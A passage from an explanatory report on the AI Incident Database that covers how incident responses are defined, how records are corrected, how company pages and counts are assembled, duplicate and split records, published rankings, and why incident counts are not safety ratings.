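The label "alleged" probably does even less to protect the people and companies it describes. It appears whether or not anyone disputes the claim, so readers have little reason to notice the label. The sentence in Incident 1552 that gives Tesla's version of events protects the company more than the label does.

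### Responses and corrections

A named party can also answer publicly through an "incident response" form, which the AIID introduced in December 2022. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) takes the idea from computer security, where organizations report attacks on themselves so that others can prepare. The AIID added a column for responses to its table of entities and promised to praise companies that submitted them.

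The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* asks parties to explain what happened, why it happened, and what they are doing to repair the harm and prevent a repeat. They can submit a response directly or contact the AIID to discuss one first.

The page also assesses two examples of responses. In July 2016, a security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping center in Palo Alto, California. The company apologized in a statement and noted that its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. The AIID accepted the statement as a response but criticized it for saying little about prevention. In the other example, Facebook announced that it had removed hundreds of fake accounts from a network that used AI-generated faces. Facebook had not deployed the fakes, but the AIID still counted the announcement as a response, on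 the grounds that a platform has a responsibility to protect its users.

Version 2 defines a response more broadly, as any concrete action that someone, such as a regulator, court, insurer or victim, takes because of the incident. This makes the "Responded" badge on incident pages ambiguous. The badge appears on Incident 642, about a ChatGPT bug that OpenAI fixed, and on Incident 1487, where the database applies the response label to a press release from Florida's attorney general announcing the criminal investigation into OpenAI. A reader could easily assume that the badge on Incident 1487 means OpenAI has given its side. Under the new definition, a bare denial might not count as a response, because it isn't a concrete action.

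A party that submits a response remains named unless the editors change the record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise tags as they learn more, to correct errors openly, and to leave a note if they change which event a record covers. When later reporting undermines a central claim, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors should revise the record to reflect the doubt. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

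Under these rules, the verdict against Hsu is not a reason to delete Incident 525, because the jury did not find that Autopilot was off. Incident 1552 is more open to deletion, because if federal investigators confirm Tesla's account, the editors will have to consider whether AI made any difference to the crash.

Atherton and McGregor set no deadline for these decisions and describe no appeal for someone who thinks a tag is wrong, such as a driver who objects to the label "deployer". That person can email the Responsible AI Collaborative at the address listed on the AI Incident Database (AIID). Copyright owners, such as a photographer who objects to the AIID's use of a picture, have a clearer procedure. The terms of use specify what a takedown notice must contain, where to send it and how the other side can contest it.

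The AIID publishes downloadable snapshots of its incident and entity records under a Creative Commons license, which lets other people copy and reuse them. If the editors later correct a record by removing a name from the live site, the name will remain in every snapshot they made before the change.

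## Company pages, counts and rankings

The AIID generates company pages automatically from the tags in incident records. When editors put Tesla in any field of a record, the software adds that incident to Tesla's page. The totals in the site's index come from the same tags, so any oddities in the tagging also affect the counts.

### How a page is put together

The page sorts a company's incidents under five headings: both developer and deployer, developer, deployer, harmed party and implicated system. The "developer" heading leaves out incidents in which the company was also the deployer, so the total number of incidents involving systems the company developed is the sum of the first two headings.

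Under each heading, the incidents with the most reports come first. These are the ones the press covered most, and they may not be the most recent or the most serious. On the AI Incident Database's *Tesla* page, the first four incidents under "developer" date from 2019 to 2022. The fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 is not among them because it had only one attached report.

Five incidents from Tesla's page illustrate the range of events behind a company's total:

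| Incident | What reportedly happened | Heading on Tesla's page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | A Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer in Florida in 2016, killing the driver | Developer and deployer |
| 30 | Tesla's factory robots performed poorly, and Model 3 production fell 500 cars a week short of its target | Developer and deployer; also harmed party |
| 187 | A YouTuber who worked for Tesla hit a bollard while testing Full Self-Driving and allegedly lost his job | Developer |
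| 920 | Scammers used purported deepfakes of Elon Musk and others to sell coins that buyers could supposedly trade for Tesla stock | Harmed party |
| 1347 | A Tesla ran into the back of another company's automated shuttle in Washington, D.C. | Implicated system |

These five incidents produce six entries because Incident 30 appears under two headings. Counting the developer and deployer fields separately would give eight. All three numbers are correct under different counting rules, so a published total means little without its rule.

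Only Incidents 52 and 187 are collisions involving Tesla's driving software. Incident 30 is about a missed production target, and in Incident 920 Tesla is a victim. Incident 1347 is a crash involving a Tesla and a shuttle operated by Beep. The Tesla's driver had made an illegal lane change, and the description doesn't mention any Tesla software. Officials said the shuttle had worked properly. The editors apparently used "Tesla" as a label for the car, and the crash now adds to the company's record.

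Below the incidents, the page lists nearly a hundred "related entities", the other names that share at least one incident with Tesla. Of these, 22 appear in the coin scam, including Donald Trump, Bank of America and "Epistemic integrity". Musk and SpaceX are also on the list, but only because of the scam, not because Musk is Tesla's chief executive.

Atherton and McGregor therefore warn against inferring ownership, partnership or control from this list. Editors can record actual relationships between two entities separately, but they have recorded far fewer of these. Counting the lines on the page is also unreliable, because some incidents appear twice under the same name, as the recall of Full Self-Driving does under "Tesla drivers".

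The site's index shows the totals in a sortable table, with counts for each role, implicated systems, related entities and responses. OpenAI, ChatGPT and "Large language model developers" have separate rows, although their totals include many of the same events.

### Split and duplicate records

Meta's total depends heavily on which record a reader opens. The AI Incident Database has separate *Meta*, *Facebook* and *Meta AI* pages, the last for the company's research arm, and Instagram has its own record. Google is similarly split, with another record on the *Google DeepMind* page.

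Adding Meta's and Facebook's totals would count some incidents twice. Incidents 471 and 169, about hate speech and ethnic violence in Ethiopia and Myanmar, are on both pages. But using Meta's page alone would miss others, such as Incident 72, in which Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" post and the police arrested him. An accurate total requires combining the pages and counting each incident number once.

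Merging the two records would not solve the problem, because editors have used the Facebook tag for both Meta and its social network. The guide treats a former name as an alias, and the company was called Facebook until 2021, but the guide also forbids merging a company with its product. Facebook is the developer and deployer in Incident 72, but one of the implicated systems in Incident 929, which is about Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election. A merge would put the company in the systems field wherever editors had meant the network. To separate the two meanings, editors would have to go through the incidents one by one.

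A third record, *Meta Platforms*, has apparently already disappeared. An undated copy of its page, apparently from an earlier version of the AI Incident Database's site, lists four incidents and does not include "Meta" among the entities related to them. All four are now on Meta's page. Editors probably merged the two records or retagged the incidents, which would have raised Meta's total by four without any new event. A researcher comparing the totals before and after could easily have reported that Meta's conduct was getting worse.

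The merge tool suggests pairs of entities with similar names. An editor chooses which one to keep, and the software then moves the other's incidents to it and redirects the old address. The ordinary interface can't undo a merge, so Atherton and McGregor tell editors to compare both pages first and never to rely on the similarity score, since a parent company and its subsidiary may have nearly identical names.

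The tool also can't fix a duplicate incident. Tesla's page includes Incident 230, in which a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida and killed "Jeremy Beren Banner", and Incident 353, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer truck in Florida and killed "Jeremy Banner". These are almost certainly the same crash. If an editor merged only the two names, Banner's page would still list both incidents, and Tesla's total would still be one too high. The editors also need to move the reports into one incident and retire the other number.

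Even without duplicates, incidents vary in how much harm they cover. Incident 560 is about a Tesla that hit one parked work truck, while Incident 889 covers at least 16 collisions that reportedly involved Tesla's remote parking feature. Incident 20, the collection of unrelated Autopilot crashes, may also include crashes that have their own records. The current guide allows a broad record and a narrower one to coexist if the broad one covers a bounded episode, but a set of unrelated crashes is not a bounded episode.

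Copies of the site also differ. The deployer field of Incident 525 is empty in one copy and lists Justine Hsu, the driver who sued Tesla, in another. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to record the date of the data they use, which at least lets someone else reproduce a count before the tags change again.

### Published rankings

Surfshark, a privacy software company, made an early ranking from the AIID's data. Facebook came first with 48 incidents, followed by Tesla with 40, OpenAI with 39, Google with 33 and Amazon with 24. The chart's percentages imply a total of a little over 500 incidents, so it probably dates from the first half of 2023. Surfshark counted companies "mentioned" in incidents and did not separate their roles.

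Tesla leads OpenAI by one incident in that ranking. The database has two records of the Banner crash, both with numbers low enough to have been there by then. If Surfshark counted both, removing the duplicate would leave the two companies tied for second place.

A second set of figures comes from the AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project that uses a large language model to classify the AIID's incidents. An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*, attributes 14% of incidents to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. According to the page, these percentages cover only incidents since 2015 whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported, and the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

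It seems likely that "unknown" is itself one of the ten. If all ten were companies, the eight below Meta would have to share the remaining 76%, averaging 9.5% each with none above Meta's 10%, and Surfshark's totals were far less even than that. If "unknown" instead accounts for almost half, the other seven companies share a little over a quarter, which is much more plausible. OpenAI would then have more than a quarter of the incidents in which the developer is one of the named companies, so the same data could support a headline figure of either 14% or nearly twice that.

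Both figures are probably out of date. The tracker's current front page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents but gives no shares for developers. The team describes the trends as indicative and says it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. The results have nevertheless appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

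### Why a high count is not a safety rating

The number of incidents on a company's page is roughly the product of four factors: how much people use its systems, how often that use causes harm (the only factor that concerns safety), how much of the harm the press reports, and how much of the coverage editors enter and tag.

Suppose that two carmakers' driving systems are equally safe, each crashing once every 10 million miles, but the first drives a billion miles and the second 100 million. The first will have 100 crashes and the second 10. If journalists cover half of the first company's crashes and a tenth of the second's, and editors enter every crash covered, the database will list 50 incidents for the first company and one for the second.

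The AIID doesn't collect data on miles driven, users or conversations, so nobody can adjust its incident counts for use from its data alone. Atherton and McGregor say that researchers should not present counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of use as the denominator. OpenAI's incident count rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but so did its number of users.

It is hard to choose a denominator for some companies' incident rates. The AI Incident Database's *Google* page includes incidents involving sexist and racist advertisements, defamatory autocomplete suggestions, the Gemini chatbot and a self-driving car that collided with a bus in 2016. Incidents could be counted per mile for the car and per search for autocomplete, but no single unit covers both. A company with many products will also tend to have more incidents than a company with one, even if each product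 is safer. A product can also change a lot under the same name, so a count of Autopilot crashes over ten years does not measure how safe the current software is.

Press coverage probably distorts the ranking as much as use does. Atherton and McGregor expect prominent companies, wealthy countries, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that most of the AIID's incidents concerned systems from American companies, and that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of all incidents. A few people's interests can therefore affect which companies rank highly. The AIID has a chart of the publications behind its reports, which gives readers some idea of the slant.

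Companies could fill many of the gaps because they know the most about their own failures. The AI Incident Database suggests that they don't because they fear lawsuits, since a list of harms is useful to anyone who wants to sue. It cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction while roughly two thousand similar cases were pending. As a result, a chatbot that publicly embarrasses its maker is much more likely to enter the database than a scoring program that fails out of public view inside a bank.

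Scams bias the counts in a different way, because when a deepfake advertisement runs on Facebook, reporters can see the platform but usually not the tool that made the video. The record of a scam that imitated the economist David Rosenberg listed Meta Platforms and WhatsApp among its implicated systems, but its developer field contained an "Unknown deepfake technology developer". Records like this raise Meta's total without raising the toolmaker's. They may explain much of the unknown half in MIT's figures, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative now finds that the most common purpose of the systems in the database is making deepfake videos.

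Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did not rely on the AIID's role labels in *Whose Risks Count?*, which compared 9,001 incidents from three databases with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Instead, they had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and its articles and identify the parties using the EU AI Act's definitions, which do not count a private user as a deployer. They mention an incident in which the AIID lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose system the hackers had exploited. They also assigned each brand or subsidiary to the company that owned it at the time, which avoids the split between Facebook and Meta.

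Their results suggest that the deployer role is hard to apply consistently, even with a written codebook. They had a second model label a sample and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across three runs, agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. Some of the inconsistency in the AIID's deployer field may therefore come from the difficulty of applying the role rather than from careless editing. This makes a ranking of developers a little more reliable than a ranking of deployers.

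### Named companies and their responses

The AIID seldom records a response from the companies it names. Richards and colleagues examined a copy of the database from 10 March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a report that editors had tagged as a response. The share was only slightly higher, at 5.8%, among incidents added since the AIID began asking for responses.

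Accountability was no greater when the developer or deployer could be identified. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer had few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for a response and for new laws followed incidents with an unknown developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes. People who have no company to complain to may turn to lawmakers instead.

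Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that harmed organizations tended to get more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users were more likely to get something like a blog post.

These patterns come from only 48 cases and could easily change as the database grows. A missing tag may also mean that editors never recorded a response. The definition at the time required a public statement from an alleged developer or deployer, so a company could pay a fine without commenting publicly and appear not to have responded. The finding is therefore better evidence about public acknowledgment than about accountability.

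Companies also rarely acknowledge incidents in their securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the researchers could match to filings from before and after the event. Companies have an obvious reason to disclose little, but they can be held legally liable for misleading investors in these filings, so they are not just ignoring a volunteer database.

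### Finding cases and repeated harms

Atherton and McGregor think the database works best as a map of documented events and worst as a census. A company page suits the first use well because it gives a lawyer, journalist or engineer a list of sourced cases that would take days to assemble with a search engine.

Researchers can also compare those cases with other records. Allmendinger and colleagues did this with 1,901 incidents and found that half involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed to investors. This finding doesn't depend on the database containing every incident or on one company having more than another. But the incidents must be a reasonable sample, so the exact share could change with better coverage.

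Tesla's page also helps readers notice repeated failures. It includes six collisions with police cars or fire trucks, three in California and one each in Connecticut, Indiana and Michigan. According to most of the titles, the emergency vehicle was parked and Autopilot was on. Without mileage figures, six crashes cannot establish that Teslas hit emergency vehicles more often than other cars do, but they are reason enough for an engineer to test how the software handles stationary vehicles.

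The same page also appears to show three fatal Florida crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck (Incidents 52, 230 and 353). There were almost certainly only two, because the database has two records of Banner's death. Two deaths in such similar circumstances are still a good reason to investigate, but readers have to compare the victims' names to get the number right.
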